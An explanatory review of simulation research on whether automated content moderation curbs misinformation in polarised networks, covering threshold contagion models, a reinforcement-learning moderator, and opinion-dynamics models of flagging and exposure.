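# Can automated content moderation reduce the spread of misinformation when polarisation is high? The evidence from simulation and its limits

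## Misinformation, polarisation and the tools of automated moderation

Automated content moderation uses software to find posts and accounts that break the law or a platform's rules, and to act on them by removing a post, banning an account, showing a post to fewer people, attaching a warning, or slowing users down before they share. The European Commission keeps a public database of the moderation decisions that platforms make in the European Union. It counted about 3.8 billion decisions from 367 platforms over the six months to September 2026. Software made 43% of them with no human involved. The count covers much more than misinformation, since online shops also report to the database and unsafe products are among the most common grounds for moderation.

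Unlike unsafe products, misinformation spreads from person to person, and in a polarised society people tend to sort themselves into groups that share an outlook and mostly hear from one another. It is not obvious whether moderation still reduces the spread of false posts under those conditions, because a tight group can either contain a falsehood or help it spread beyond the group.

A single contact can be enough to pass on a disease, which researchers call simple contagion. A person may need to hear a doubtful claim about vaccines from several friends before believing it, which makes the claim a complex contagion. *Optimal modularity in complex contagion* (Nematzadeh, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) explains that clusters of closely connected people only slow a simple contagion, but can either help or hinder a complex one.

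Suppose every user has eight contacts and adopts a claim once three of them hold it. Three believers far apart in a large network will rarely have a contact in common, so the claim usually spreads no further. If the three belong to a close-knit group, several members will know all of them and adopt the claim. Soon other members also have three believing contacts, and before long the whole group holds it. An outsider with only one friend in the group will not adopt the claim, so it spreads beyond the group only if enough outsiders have three friends inside. Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion*, liken the tight community to an incubator, where information can reach a critical mass before it spreads further.

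If a group's isolation already keeps a claim inside it, removing posts does little for outsiders, who would not have adopted the claim anyway. If the group is close to critical mass and has many ties to outsiders, removing a few posts early might stop a large cascade. The remedy also depends on the cause. *The spread of low-credibility content* (2017) sets out three options: teaching news literacy if human cognitive limits drive the problem, changing feed algorithms if platforms foster closed groups, and detecting bots if automated accounts cause most of the harm.

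### What counts as misinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. Some authorities define it more narrowly. *Information Disorder*, a 2017 Council of Europe report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, uses its title as an umbrella term for three types of information, distinguished by falseness and harm. Mis-information is false information that people share without meaning harm, dis-information is false information that people knowingly share to cause harm, and mal-information is genuine information that people share to cause harm, often by making private material public. The report also lists three phases of information disorder (creation, reproduction and distribution) and three elements (agent, message and interpreter). Automated moderation mostly concerns the message and its distribution.

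Johansson, Enock and colleagues (2022), in *How can we combat online misinformation?*, drop the condition about intent and apply "misinformation" to all false information online. This usage is more practical for automated moderation because a sincere believer and a paid propagandist can post the same sentence, and a classifier receives the text or image of a post and perhaps some account data.

Checking posts one at a time is slow, so many studies instead count low-credibility content, which comes from sources that raters have judged unreliable. Researchers can count millions of posts this way, but the method is less accurate because it includes correct articles from unreliable sites and misses falsehoods that users type out without linking to anything.

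### Opinions, ties and dislike

"Polarisation" covers several conditions that need not occur together. Opinion polarisation is how far apart opinions lie. It is highest in a town where half the residents rate a vaccine mandate 0 out of 10 and the other half rate it 10. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes one common measure, which divides the standard deviation of the opinions by half the length of the scale. The divided town scores 1. A town split evenly between 4 and 6 scores 0.2, and full agreement scores 0, even on an extreme view. An even spread over the whole scale scores about 0.58, which the review suggests as a dividing line between consensus and polarisation. Researchers have no agreed way to rank the cases in between.

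Network polarisation, also called segregation or clustering, is the extent to which members of a group are connected to each other rather than to outsiders. Members of a football forum who follow hardly anyone else on the platform form a segregated network, even if their views on vaccines vary as widely as those of other users. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political camp. Two neighbours may want the same tax rate and still distrust each other because they vote for different parties.

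An echo chamber needs both dense ties and shared leanings. Starnini and colleagues therefore distinguish it from plain segregation by testing whether users' opinions correlate closely with the average opinion of their contacts. An older definition by Jamieson and Cappella, cited in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* (2024), describes a closed media space that can "magnify the messages delivered within it and insulate them from rebuttal". *On the impossibility of breaking the echo chamber effect in social media* models echo chambers but acknowledges that how common they are on real platforms is disputed.

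In the threshold models, such as the one in *Echo chambers and viral misinformation* (Törnberg, 2018), "opinion polarisation" refers to how much more easily members of one cluster accept a claim that suits them, not to the distance between two camps.

### The tools and where they act

Definitions of moderation differ mainly in scope. The EU's Digital Services Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, includes activities, "whether automated or not", that address illegal or rule-breaking content, through measures such as demotion, demonetisation, disabling of access and removal. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) uses a narrower definition, limited to systems that classify users' content and then decide what happens to it or to the account. This excludes recommender systems, the software that orders a feed. A study of misinformation needs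 to consider them because demotion works by changing that order.

The software identifies content by matching or by prediction. Matching converts each upload into a short string of data, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known items. Changing one pixel produces a completely different string with an ordinary cryptographic hash, so anyone could evade the check by adding a border. Moderation systems therefore tend to use perceptual hashes, which record features such as shapes and corners and still match after small edits. After the 2019 mosque attack in Christchurch, Facebook reported at least 1.5 million uploads of the killer's video in 24 hours, of which its systems blocked about 1.2 million before they appeared.

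A false claim in new wording does not match any stored fingerprint. To detect it, a platform needs a classifier, trained on human-labelled examples, that estimates whether a new post is false.

Once the system has flagged a post or an account, the platform can intervene before users see the content, before they believe it, or before they reshare it.

| Tool | What the platform does | Where it acts |
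|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Closes the account of a user who spreads misinformation | Before the post: it prevents new ones from that account |
| Removal | Blocks a post at upload or deletes it later | Between post and exposure |
| Demotion | Shows the post to fewer users or lower in the feed | Between post and exposure, in part |
| Label | Attaches a warning or a fact-check to the post | Between exposure and belief |
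| Friction | Adds a pause or a prompt before the user can share | Before resharing |

These categories overlap in practice. A label may make readers embarrassed to share a post without changing what they believe. People also share things they do not believe or have not read, and the prompts that Johansson and colleagues describe address this by asking users whether they would like to open an article before sharing its headline. Timing matters most for removal. Blocking a post at upload prevents all exposure on that platform, whereas deleting it after a day does nothing about the people who have already seen it. Banning an account removes its ties to its followers as well as its posts.

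### Why researchers simulate

Much of the research on these tools relies on agent-based models. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes such a model as a collection of agents with certain attributes, an environment in which they interact, and rules for their behaviour. To study misinformation, a researcher might generate a network of a thousand simulated users, give each a threshold for accepting a claim, and start a false claim with one of them. At each step, the program checks each user's contacts and applies the threshold rule, until nothing changes. Because the connections are random, the researcher repeats the run many times, then does the same with moderation switched on and compares the averages.

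Simulation is attractive partly because platforms control the data and the feed, and Gorwa and colleagues note how guarded the companies are about their moderation systems. An outside team cannot switch demotion off for a country to see what happens, and a platform that did so would expose people to falsehoods for the sake of a test. *Content-Agnostic Moderation* (2024) cites both access and ethics as reasons for building a simulation. For Larooij and Törnberg (2025), the value of simulation is that it can show how interactions between individuals would add up under rules that no platform has adopted.

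There is also a statistical reason to use simulation, which would remain even if platforms gave researchers full access. Suppose each false post leads on average to 1.2 reshares, so its spread grows, and a prompt before sharing cuts this by a quarter, to 0.9. Below one, every chain eventually dies out, in this case after ten posts on average. An experiment that showed the prompt to a few thousand users across the platform would detect the drop of a quarter but miss the collapse. Some people in the comparison group would also follow users who see the prompt and so receive fewer false posts, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups. Starnini and colleagues argue that feed algorithms change how people interact as well as how each person behaves alone, and conclude that predicting their effects calls for agent-based models. The calculation above works only because it assumes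 that one contact is enough to pass a post on. When people need several contacts before they believe a post, the outcome depends on who is connected to whom, and a short calculation can seldom replace the simulation.

Sources can adapt as well. After a platform removes some posts or accounts, other accounts may compensate by sharing more. A trial that lasts only weeks may end before this compensation begins.

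These simulations depend on rules that the researcher chose. Researchers use calibration and validation to connect a model to real data. Calibration sets the model's parameters so that its output matches observed data, for example by adjusting the rate of resharing until simulated cascades are as large as those on Twitter in a given month. Validation then tests the model against observations that were not used in calibration, such as the cascades of a later month or the response to a real ban. Starnini and colleagues report that the literature has used both words inconsistently, so the word "validated" alone does not show how a model was tested. Many models in the field are meant only to show that a few rules are enough to produce a pattern such as polarisation. Those rules are then a possible explanation, but not necessarily the correct one, because quite different rules can produce the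 same pattern.

Larooij and Törnberg point out that simple rules also cannot represent reasoning or dialogue well, which is why some recent simulations use language models to simulate the users.

### What studies measure

Studies that report that moderation "works" can be using different measures of success. The easiest measure is the number of false posts or of accounts that publish them. The Social Science Research Council's *How misinformation spreads* warns against reading much into such counts, noting that news reports of tens of thousands of bots on Twitter seldom mentioned that the platform had roughly 160 million daily users at the time. Counts also leave out how many people read each post, and one false post read by a million people matters more than a thousand that nobody opens.

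Reach is the number of different people who see a claim, and exposure is how often they see it. Demotion could halve total exposure and leave reach almost unchanged if everyone who used to see a claim twice now saw it once. That might be a real improvement for a claim that needs repetition to convince people. The threshold models use a stricter outcome, virality, which Törnberg defines as the share of simulation runs in which a claim reaches more than half of users. If a claim spreads through a cluster containing a fifth of users in every run but never goes further, its virality is zero, so a tool that removed it from the cluster completely would show no improvement on this measure.

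Platforms don't record belief directly, so field studies usually have to ask people about it, whereas simulations can measure it directly. *Mathematical modeling of disinformation and effectiveness of mitigation policies* records the fraction of agents who hold each opinion once a run has settled. The choice of summary still matters. *Integration of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Agent-based Simulation* (Lomasto, Camoia and colleagues, 2026) puts an automated moderator into a threshold model. It tracks the share of agents spreading the false claim and, separately, the average opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.66 or more means support for the claim. If warnings moved 30 out of 100 agents from 0.9 to 0.7, the average would fall by 0.06 but the number of supporters would stay the same.

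Finally, segregation describes the network rather than the claim, and it can worsen while the other measures improve. If a platform banned the few accounts with followers in both camps, it would have fewer false posts, but the two camps would follow fewer of the same accounts.

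## Threshold models of an echo chamber, with and without an automated moderator

In 2018 the sociologist Petter Törnberg built a small simulation to test whether an echo chamber makes a false claim more likely to spread through a whole network. Computer scientists at the University of Salerno later added a rival true claim and an automated moderator. Because the two models share most of their settings, they can together test whether moderation helps when a claim starts inside a polarised group.

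### How Törnberg's model works

Törnberg treats a false claim as a complex contagion, partly because people feel pressure to conform when many of their contacts assert the same thing. Each simulated user has an activation threshold, written θ, and adopts the claim once the share of contacts who hold it exceeds θ. One run has five steps:

1. The program creates 100 users and places 400 mutual ties between random pairs, which gives each user 8 ties on average.
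2. It assigns 20 users to a cluster, deletes a fraction P_n of the ties that cross the cluster's border, and replaces each with a tie between two members. P_n is the network polarisation. At 0 the network stays random, and at 0.85 the program relocates 85% of the border ties.
3. It gives users outside the cluster the threshold θ and cluster members the lower threshold θ − P_o, where P_o is the opinion polarisation.
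4. It picks a random cluster member and makes that user and all of their contacts believe the claim.
5. It then applies the threshold rule to all users, step after step, until nothing changes.

A run counts towards virality only if more than half of the users hold the claim at the end. Törnberg ran each combination of settings 1,000 times, with a new random network each time.

With θ at 0.27 and P_o at 0, virality was about 65% in a network without a cluster. It began to rise at a P_n of about 0.4, passed 85% near 0.6, and fell quickly above 0.7. Chance variation over 1,000 runs is about three percentage points either way, too little to explain the rise. Starting the claim in a partly closed group was enough to increase its spread, even though cluster members in these runs were no more credulous than anyone else.

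Nematzadeh and colleagues had described a similar optimum in 2014, with networks of up to 25,000 users. Törnberg also cites a contrary result, a proof by David Easley and Jon Kleinberg that clusters obstruct a complex contagion. Their proof assumes that the claim starts outside the cluster, that every user must accept it for the spread to count as successful, and that all users have the same number of ties. Törnberg drops all three assumptions. Where the claim starts matters most for moderation, because a cluster can shelter a claim that begins inside it and still resist one that arrives from outside.

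### Why some isolation helps a claim and more isolation traps it

Simple arithmetic reproduces the pattern. In a network of 100 users, 1,600 of the 4,950 possible pairs consist of a cluster member and an outsider. If the program places 400 ties at random, on average about 129 connect a member to an outsider and about 15 connect two members. The table shows how these averages change as the program relocates ties.

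| | P_n = 0 | P_n = 0.6 | P_n = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties across the border | 129 | 52 | 13 |
| Ties inside the cluster | 15 | 93 | 132 |
| Ties per cluster member | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Ties per outsider | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Believers at the start | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Outsiders with two or more contacts in the cluster | 39 | 11 | 1 |

At θ = 0.27, a user with eight ties needs three believing contacts, because two out of eight is only 0.25. A user with seven ties needs two, because two out of seven is 0.286.

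In the random network, the nine initial believers are mostly scattered outside the "cluster", whose members have only one or two ties to one another. With no concentrated group of believers, whether the claim spreads depends on luck. At a P_n of 0.6, about ten of the thirteen initial believers are cluster members. A typical member who does not yet believe the claim has twelve ties and needs four believing contacts to adopt it, but already has four or five, so the rest of the cluster soon adopts it. About eleven outsiders then have at least two believing contacts in the cluster, and those with seven ties or fewer adopt the claim and expose their own contacts to it.

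At 0.9 the cluster fills even faster, but only about one outsider has two contacts there. Most outsiders have none. For a user with seven ties, one believing contact is a share of 0.14, well below the threshold. Firmer belief or repetition within the cluster would not help, because the rule counts only the share of contacts who believe.

Relocating ties has two side effects that also help the claim spread. Each relocation takes one tie from an outsider and adds one tie-end to the cluster. As P_n rises from 0 to 0.6, the group of initial believers therefore grows from 9 to 13, and the average outsider drops from eight ties to seven, which at θ = 0.27 lowers the requirement from three contacts to two. Some of the rise from 65% to 85% may come from these side effects rather than from the shelter that the cluster provides.

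The order in which users adopted the claim is better evidence for shelter. Törnberg found that in successful runs with P_n between 0.7 and 0.85, almost all adopters in the first few steps were cluster members. Outsiders followed in a longer wave that peaked around the sixth or seventh step.

### When the cluster is also inclined to believe

Lowering some users' thresholds helps a claim spread, whoever those users are. To separate this effect from the effect of grouping them together, Törnberg ran a control that gave the same reduction to randomly chosen users. The cluster increased virality much more when its own members had the lowered thresholds, so the two kinds of polarisation reinforced each other.

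As opinion polarisation rose, virality peaked at lower levels of network polarisation. Credulous members need fewer ties among themselves to convince one another, so ties to outsiders do more to spread the claim. At very high levels of opinion polarisation, clustering added little to virality because members would have adopted the claim even in a random network. In this model, a group that is eager to believe a claim therefore spreads it most widely when it is well connected to outsiders.

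Törnberg repeated the experiment on networks built from six months of retweets between politicians in several countries. The number of retweets between two politicians set the probability of a tie, and the program generated 200 networks for each of 37 combinations of country and party. Virality again peaked at a P_n of about 0.55 to 0.6. The peak no longer moved clearly with opinion polarisation, probably because parties with very active members have many ties inside and outside the party. These runs make it less likely that the pattern depends on random networks. They do not test whether people adopt claims by threshold, since the simulated politicians followed the same rule. Törnberg warns that other factors may overshadow the mechanism on real platforms.

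Starnini and colleagues describe a later hybrid model in which some types of user need one contact and others need several. In that model, the spread depended strongly on whether the claim began in the minority or the majority, so the same echo chamber could affect the two communities unequally.

### Trapped, able to break out, or spreading almost regardless

These models have three regimes, in which a claim stays trapped in the cluster, can break out by chance, or spreads almost regardless of how the network is arranged. *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (2023) reports a similar division in a model where users hold sets of connected beliefs: no diffusion, diffusion only in the community where the belief started, and global diffusion. The belief spread globally when enough people held it at the start and there were enough ties between the communities.

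The regime depends on the claim as well as the network. Törnberg found that virality changes abruptly with θ, so two claims that differ slightly in how convincing they are can spread very differently in the same network. If θ rises from 0.27 to 0.342, a user with seven ties needs three contacts instead of two. At a P_n of 0.6, about eleven outsiders have two contacts in the cluster but only about two have three, so most of the routes out of the cluster close.

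Moderation can reduce the spread of a claim most when the claim may or may not spread widely. When it is almost certain to spread, a moderator has to block many routes quickly and at the same time.

How quickly a claim spreads also depends on the network. Peng and Nematzadeh (2019), in *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion*, found that some intermediate level of clustering always gives the fastest spread. That level depends on how many users start with the claim and on the cascade size of interest. A moderator may therefore have the least time to act at a level of clustering slightly different from the one where the claim is most likely to prevail.

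### A moderator that learns by trial and error

Lomasto and colleagues kept Törnberg's 100 users, 8 ties and cluster of 20, but added a true claim, which starts with a randomly chosen user outside the cluster and that user's contacts. Undecided users start at 0.5 on the model's opinion scale and move in steps of 0.1. Two steps up make a user a supporter of the false claim (0.66 or above), and two steps down make a user a supporter of the true one (0.33 or below). Each run lasts 100 steps.

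The moderator is software that can intervene every few steps. *Turning AI into a regulatory sandbox* (Zaccagnino, Lettieri and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, calls it a metaphor for the public authority. The moderator receives three numbers from the simulation: the share of users who support the false claim, the average opinion, and a measure of how many of the most influential users support the claim. It then chooses one of four actions, without reading any posts.

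- Warn: the program attaches a lasting warning to every user. Whenever a warned user is about to change opinion, the change goes through with a probability of only 10%.
- Repeat true news: ten chosen users receive the true claim once per step, for as many steps as they have contacts. Each time, the chance that it moves their opinion equals their own threshold θ.
- Fix opinions: the program sets the five users with the most ties to the true opinion and keeps them there for the rest of the run.
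- Wait: the moderator does nothing.

The moderator learns when to use each action through deep Q-learning. Di Pierno (2023), in *A hybrid environment for the simulation and analisys of fake news’ dynamics*, a Salerno master's thesis that extends the same simulator, explains the method. Q(s, a) stands for the total reward that the software can expect if it takes action a in situation s and chooses as well as possible from then on. The best possible values satisfy the Bellman equation:

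Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the expected value, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. If a warning brings a reward of 1 now and leads to a situation whose best action is worth 5, then with γ at 0.9 the warning is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. After each action, the program moves its old estimate towards this sum.

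The three numbers that the moderator receives can take too many values for a table of estimates to cover, so a small neural network estimates the worth of each action from them ("deep" refers to this network). During training, the software sometimes picks an action at random, in case an option it rates poorly turns out to be good. It also stores past steps and learns from random batches of them, which makes training more stable.

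What the moderator learns depends on its reward. Lomasto and colleagues start with the mean of two numbers, the inverse of the average opinion and the inverse of the measure for influential users. They then subtract the change in the share of false believers since the previous step, and add 1 if that share did not grow. Suppose the average opinion is 0.5 and the measure for influential users is 0.2. The inverses are 2 and 5, and their mean is 3.5. If the share of false believers falls by five percentage points, the reward is 3.5 + 0.05 + 1 = 4.55. If it rises by five points, the reward is 3.5 − 0.05 = 3.45.

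A separate rule gives repeated warnings and repeated fixing a reward of 1 if at most half of the users support the false claim, and 0 otherwise. Since both measures lie between 0 and 1, every other choice receives at least about 1, even while the false claim is gaining support. The reward therefore does little to encourage a second warning or fix. Apart from this rule, there is no penalty for intervening.

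### Results by credulity and speed

Lomasto and colleagues ran each simulation 300 times, with P_o set to 0, for three thresholds and three intervals between actions. Chance variation is larger than in Törnberg's runs, up to about six percentage points either way.

| Threshold θ | Contacts needed with 7 or 8 ties | Virality without a moderator | Effect of the moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 2 or 3 | Above 80% for P_n between 0.2 and 0.8 | Average virality below 50% only with action every 2 steps |
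| 0.342 | 3 or 3 | Highest, above 40%, for P_n between 0.6 and 0.8 | Lower virality even with action every 5 steps |
| 0.414 | 3 or 4 | Below 20% even at its highest | Hardly any; the moderator was unnecessary |

When users were credulous and the moderator acted every five steps, the curve looked much the same as it did without a moderator. The moderator helped most when network polarisation (P_n) was between 0.4 and 0.8, especially if it acted every two steps. At higher polarisation, the cluster's isolation already kept the claim from reaching most outsiders.

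The table's rows correspond fairly well to the regimes. At a threshold of 0.27, the claim almost always spreads unless the cluster is nearly cut off from the rest of the network. At 0.342, it can spread beyond the cluster, but even a slow moderator prevents this in some runs. At 0.414, it seldom spreads far.

Timing probably explains much of the difference between intervals. In Törnberg's successful runs, the wave of outsiders peaked around step six or seven. A moderator that acts every five steps may act once before that peak, while one that acts every two steps acts three times. The Salerno model's timetable will have been different, because it includes a rival claim and takes two moves to convert an undecided user, but in either model a moderator has a harder task if it acts after the outsiders have been convinced. The faster moderator also acts more often, up to 50 times in a run compared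 with 20, and the experiment does not separate the effect of acting early from that of acting often.

Lomasto and colleagues then raised P_o to 0.27. When θ = 0.27, this lowers the cluster's threshold to zero, so a single believing contact is enough to persuade a member. The claim becomes a simple contagion inside the cluster but remains a complex one outside. When θ = 0.342, the cluster's threshold is 0.072, and one believing contact is still enough for any member with up to 13 ties. When θ = 0.414, the threshold is 0.144, and a member with 12 ties needs two believing contacts. Without a moderator, virality was higher than before at every threshold and every level of network polarisation. A moderator that acted every two steps reduced virality, but the cluster's credulity still affected it considerably.

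These runs are a weaker test of moderation under polarised opinions than they seem. In Törnberg's model only one claim circulates, so a low threshold can represent a group's readiness to believe a claim that suits it. In the Salerno model each user has the same threshold for both claims. A cluster member with a threshold of zero is swayed as easily by a contact who holds the true claim as by one who holds the false claim, whereas committed partisans would accept one and resist the other. Repetition also has an odd effect, because its chance of success equals the user's threshold. It works best on the most sceptical users and has no effect on members whose threshold is zero.

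### How much of the gain could a platform reproduce?

The simulated moderator has exact data on how many users believe the false claim and which influential users are among them. A real platform would have to infer this from posts, using software that makes mistakes. Even with perfect information, it could not use the strongest of the four actions, because no platform can control what its users think.

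In a threshold model, fixing accounts at the true opinion is far more effective than banning them. Suppose a user has eight contacts, three of whom believe the false claim, and a threshold θ of 0.27. The share of believers is 0.375, so the user adopts the claim. Banning one of the three leaves two believers among seven contacts, a share of 0.286, and the user still adopts it. Fixing one of the three at the true opinion instead leaves two believers among eight, a share of 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the user does not adopt it. The fixed contact stays in the network, where it permanently counts against the false claim and also spreads the true one.

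The choice of users adds to this power. At a P_n of 0.6, cluster members have about twelve ties and outsiders about seven, so the five best-connected users will mostly be cluster members. Fixing them would immediately convert up to a quarter of the echo chamber. Lomasto and colleagues compare this to the work of trusted sources such as online newspapers. A newspaper with a large audience can spread true news, but unlike most of these users, it is not a former member of the echo chamber whom everyone there still follows.

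Di Pierno's experiments suggest that fixing users' opinions accounts for much of the moderator's success. They used a network in which users join, leave and change ties at random, with 100 runs per setting. Changing the share of users whose opinions the moderator could fix affected virality very significantly. Raising the share it could reach in other ways from 10% to 30% made little difference. Warnings went to everyone by default, so the second comparison mostly concerns the repetition of true news. Di Pierno notes that fixing opinions would cost much more in reality than sending warnings, and proposes including such costs in the reward.

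Warnings are closer to what platforms do, but their effect in this model is hard to interpret. As Lomasto and colleagues describe the rule, a warning slows every change of opinion, including a change towards the truth. With warnings, an undecided user whose contacts keep pushing the same way would need about 20 steps to become a supporter, instead of two. Given enough time, most such users would still be convinced. Because each run stops after 100 steps, a cascade that the warnings had only slowed could still be spreading at the end and be counted as contained.

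Di Pierno describes a slightly different version, in which warnings affect only undecided users and those who already support the false claim, with a separate setting for each group. Under the stated rule, a higher setting allows more changes of opinion, so it should weaken the warning. Yet when Di Pierno raised the setting for undecided users from 0.3 to 0.5, virality fell among the most credulous populations. More undecided users may have adopted the true claim, or the program may not work as described. Either way, the result is not a sound basis for deciding how strong a real warning label should be.

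The preprint by Lomasto and colleagues reports only the combined effect of all four actions and leaves the effect of each one to future work. It also compares the trained moderator only with no moderator. A program that fixed five opinions at the start, warned everyone two steps later and then stopped might do just as well, in which case training the moderator would add nothing. Zaccagnino and colleagues likewise present the project as ongoing research, meant to let software try increasingly complex strategies as the model becomes more realistic.

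The finding about timing and credulity is the most likely to generalise, since it follows from how cascades grow in a threshold model and does not depend on any one moderator action. The size of the reductions is less likely to generalise. The moderator cannot remove or demote content or ban accounts, and rerunning the simulation without its power to fix opinions would show how much warnings and repetition achieve by themselves.

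## Models in which users and news sources react to moderation

In the threshold models, users and news sources do not respond to moderation by dropping contacts, leaving the platform or publishing something different. Other models allow such responses, usually one or two at a time. Several of these models track only opinions, so even if moderation raises polarisation in them, that does not show how it affects the spread of misinformation.

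### People who listen only to those close to them

Many models of opinion change use a rule called bounded confidence, under which two people influence each other only if their opinions already differ by no more than a set distance, ε. Let x_i and x_j be their opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. If |x_i − x_j| ≤ ε, both people move:

x_i(t + 1) = x_i(t) + μ[x_j(t) − x_i(t)]

x_j(t + 1) = x_j(t) + μ[x_i(t) − x_j(t)]

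The factor μ sets how far two people's opinions move towards each other, and at 0.5 they meet in the middle. With μ at 0.5 and ε at 0.3, people at 0.4 and 0.6 both end up at 0.5, while people at 0.2 and 0.8 have no effect on each other. If anyone can meet anyone, the number of large camps that remain is roughly 1/(2ε), rounded down. An ε of 0.2 leaves two camps and an ε of 0.35 leaves one.

In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) added a feed that favours like-minded contacts. The chance of meeting someone whose opinion differs by d is proportional to d^(−γ), where γ is the strength of the bias. At γ = 1, a user is four times as likely to meet someone whose opinion differs by 0.1 as someone whose opinion differs by 0.4, and at γ = 1.6 about nine times as likely.

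In populations of 500 with ε = 0.35, a second camp began to appear once γ reached 1.3. Populations that still reached consensus took far longer. At ε = 0.4, the number of interactions grew roughly as exp(γ^3.4), so it was about 140 times as high at γ = 1.6 as without bias. A population that started with a gap in the middle of the scale needed a larger ε to reach consensus, and the biased feed made consensus harder still.

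A platform that reduced quarrels by keeping opponents out of each other's feeds would in effect raise γ. But the model contains no moderator and no true or false claims, and its only outcome is the number of opinion camps. Nobody in the model ever moves away from anyone else, so polarisation here means that camps fail to merge.

Malhotra (2026) uses the same rule in *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, a model that does include misinformation. Attention to low-credibility content wears down a shared stock of trust, and the loss of trust makes credible content harder to process. Users also replace contacts who differ from them. Trust recovery depended mostly on how quickly credible content repaired trust compared with the harm from misinformation. The way users chose new contacts determined whether the population split into clusters, so restoring trust might do little to reconnect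 the camps. However, Malhotra does not test any moderation policy, and the settings for the polarised outcome include a population whose preferences already fall into two groups.

### News sources that try to avoid flags

Bounded confidence leaves out the hostility that leads people to report posts and drop contacts. Coscia and Rossi (2022), in *How minimizing conflicts could lead to polarization on social media*, include it. They simulate 942 users and 800 news sources, each with a political position between −1 and +1, and most start near 0. In a typical run a user has about 17 friends, often with similar views, and follows six or seven sources. Each step has five parts:

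1. Every source publishes an item that carries the source's own position. Users reshare the item if its position is less than ρ from their own, flag it if the difference exceeds φ, and otherwise ignore it. Friends who receive a reshared item apply the same rule.
2. Users move towards friends and items within φ of their own position and away from those further off. Their volatility, σ, sets how strongly they react.
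3. The program calculates the average position of each source's audience and the number of flags that an item at that position would attract. The source moves there if this would reduce its flags by enough.
4. Users unfollow sources that are further away than φ and choose new ones closer to their own position.
5. They also drop friends who are further away than φ, and befriend people who follow the same sources as they do.

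Coscia and Rossi call φ tolerance. With ρ at 0.08 and φ at 0.1, a user at 0.30 reshares an item at 0.35, ignores one at 0.39 and flags one at 0.45. A source's reduction in flags is the current number minus the expected number, divided by the current number plus one. A source that now receives nine flags and would receive four after moving has a reduction of 0.5. The source moves if the reduction exceeds its "integrity", which they varied between 0 and 0.4.

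At a tolerance of 0.1, users flagged most of the articles that reached them, and the population split into a moderate centre and a cluster at each extreme. Easier resharing made the extreme clusters larger because it brought posts to people who disliked them. At tolerances of 0.2 and 0.3, users and sources converged towards the middle.

The effect of volatility depended on tolerance. Among intolerant users, higher volatility increased polarisation, and at σ = 1 the moderate centre disappeared. Among very tolerant users, high volatility brought opinions closer together, because almost everything they read pulled them closer rather than pushing them away.

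A source that follows its audience to avoid flags moves towards the middle if the audience is mixed, but towards an extreme if its critics have already unfollowed it. Yet raising the sources' integrity hardly changed how polarised users or sources became, so most of the polarisation probably came from users pushing one another away and cutting ties. The model cannot isolate the effect of flagging, because φ also controls repulsion and unfollowing.

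Coscia and Rossi compared the simulated opinions with those of Twitter users who had posted about abortion in the United States. They estimated each user's position from the news sites the user linked to, counted users in bins 0.1 wide, and correlated the counts with the model's. Across 256 combinations of settings, the correlation ranged from −0.492 to 0.717. The model fitted the data best when tolerance was low, volatility was high and resharing was easy.

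Coscia and Rossi used the same data to choose the best settings, so what they call validation is closer to calibration. A correlation of 0.717 leaves about half of the variation between bins unexplained. The comparison shows that the model can produce a similar spread of opinions, but it does not test whether flags and backlash caused that spread on Twitter.

Items in this model have a political position but are neither true nor false, so the model measures only polarisation. A flag means that a user disagrees with an item. Coscia and Rossi had earlier found that ordinary flagging systems penalise neutral and factual sources, which is a reason for platforms not to treat flags as evidence of falsehood.

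### When neutral rules silence one side

The platform in that model does not act on the flags. In *Spiral of Silence*, Bao and Liu (2025) consider a platform that removes toxic posts, and argue that removing them can polarise what people post even if the rules treat both camps alike.

Removing toxic posts leaves more attention for civil ones. Suppose 70% of users belong to one camp and a civil post gains 100 readers at random. About 70 of those readers will be opponents if the author is in the minority, compared with about 30 if the author is in the majority. If people are hostile to the other camp even when a post is civil, the minority author can expect more abuse and may stop posting. The effect requires both strong affective polarisation and camps of unequal size. Personalised feeds protect minority authors from hostile readers, but they narrow those authors' reach and can bring back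 toxicity within each camp.

Bao and Liu model toxicity, not misinformation, and their outcome is the mix of content that people create. Their argument could apply to misinformation if removing false posts also gave the remaining posts more hostile readers, but they do not model this. Moderation also does not always have the effect they describe. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) found that the estimated polarisation of contributors and notes fell after the Community Notes system on X began to reward agreement between people with different viewpoints.

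### Limiting amplification or changing exposure

A platform can also leave every post up but change whose posts people see. *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media* (Theologis, Gionis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which a person's expressed opinion is a weighted average of their fixed inner opinion and the opinions their contacts express. With equal weights, someone whose inner opinion is 0.9 and whose contacts express an average opinion of 0.3 expresses 0.6.

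The Poster-Observer model gives each user a probability of posting and a probability of reading the feed at each step. Lowering a user's posting probability limits how far the platform amplifies that user. Changing the reading probability alters how much a user sees of their contacts' opinions, but not which posts they see. The platform has a limited budget for adjusting these probabilities and tries to minimise "conflict", the sum of polarisation (the variance of opinions) and disagreement (the differences between connected users).

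On real networks of up to 1.3 million users, changing only how much users posted reduced conflict much more than changing only how much they read. An algorithm that could change both used 61–72% of its budget on posting. It mostly reduced posting by extreme users and increased posting by moderates, while making extreme users read more. The starting values may explain some of the advantage of changing posting. Ninety per cent of users began with a 0.9 probability of reading and a 0.1 probability of posting, so the platform had much more room to increase posting than reading.

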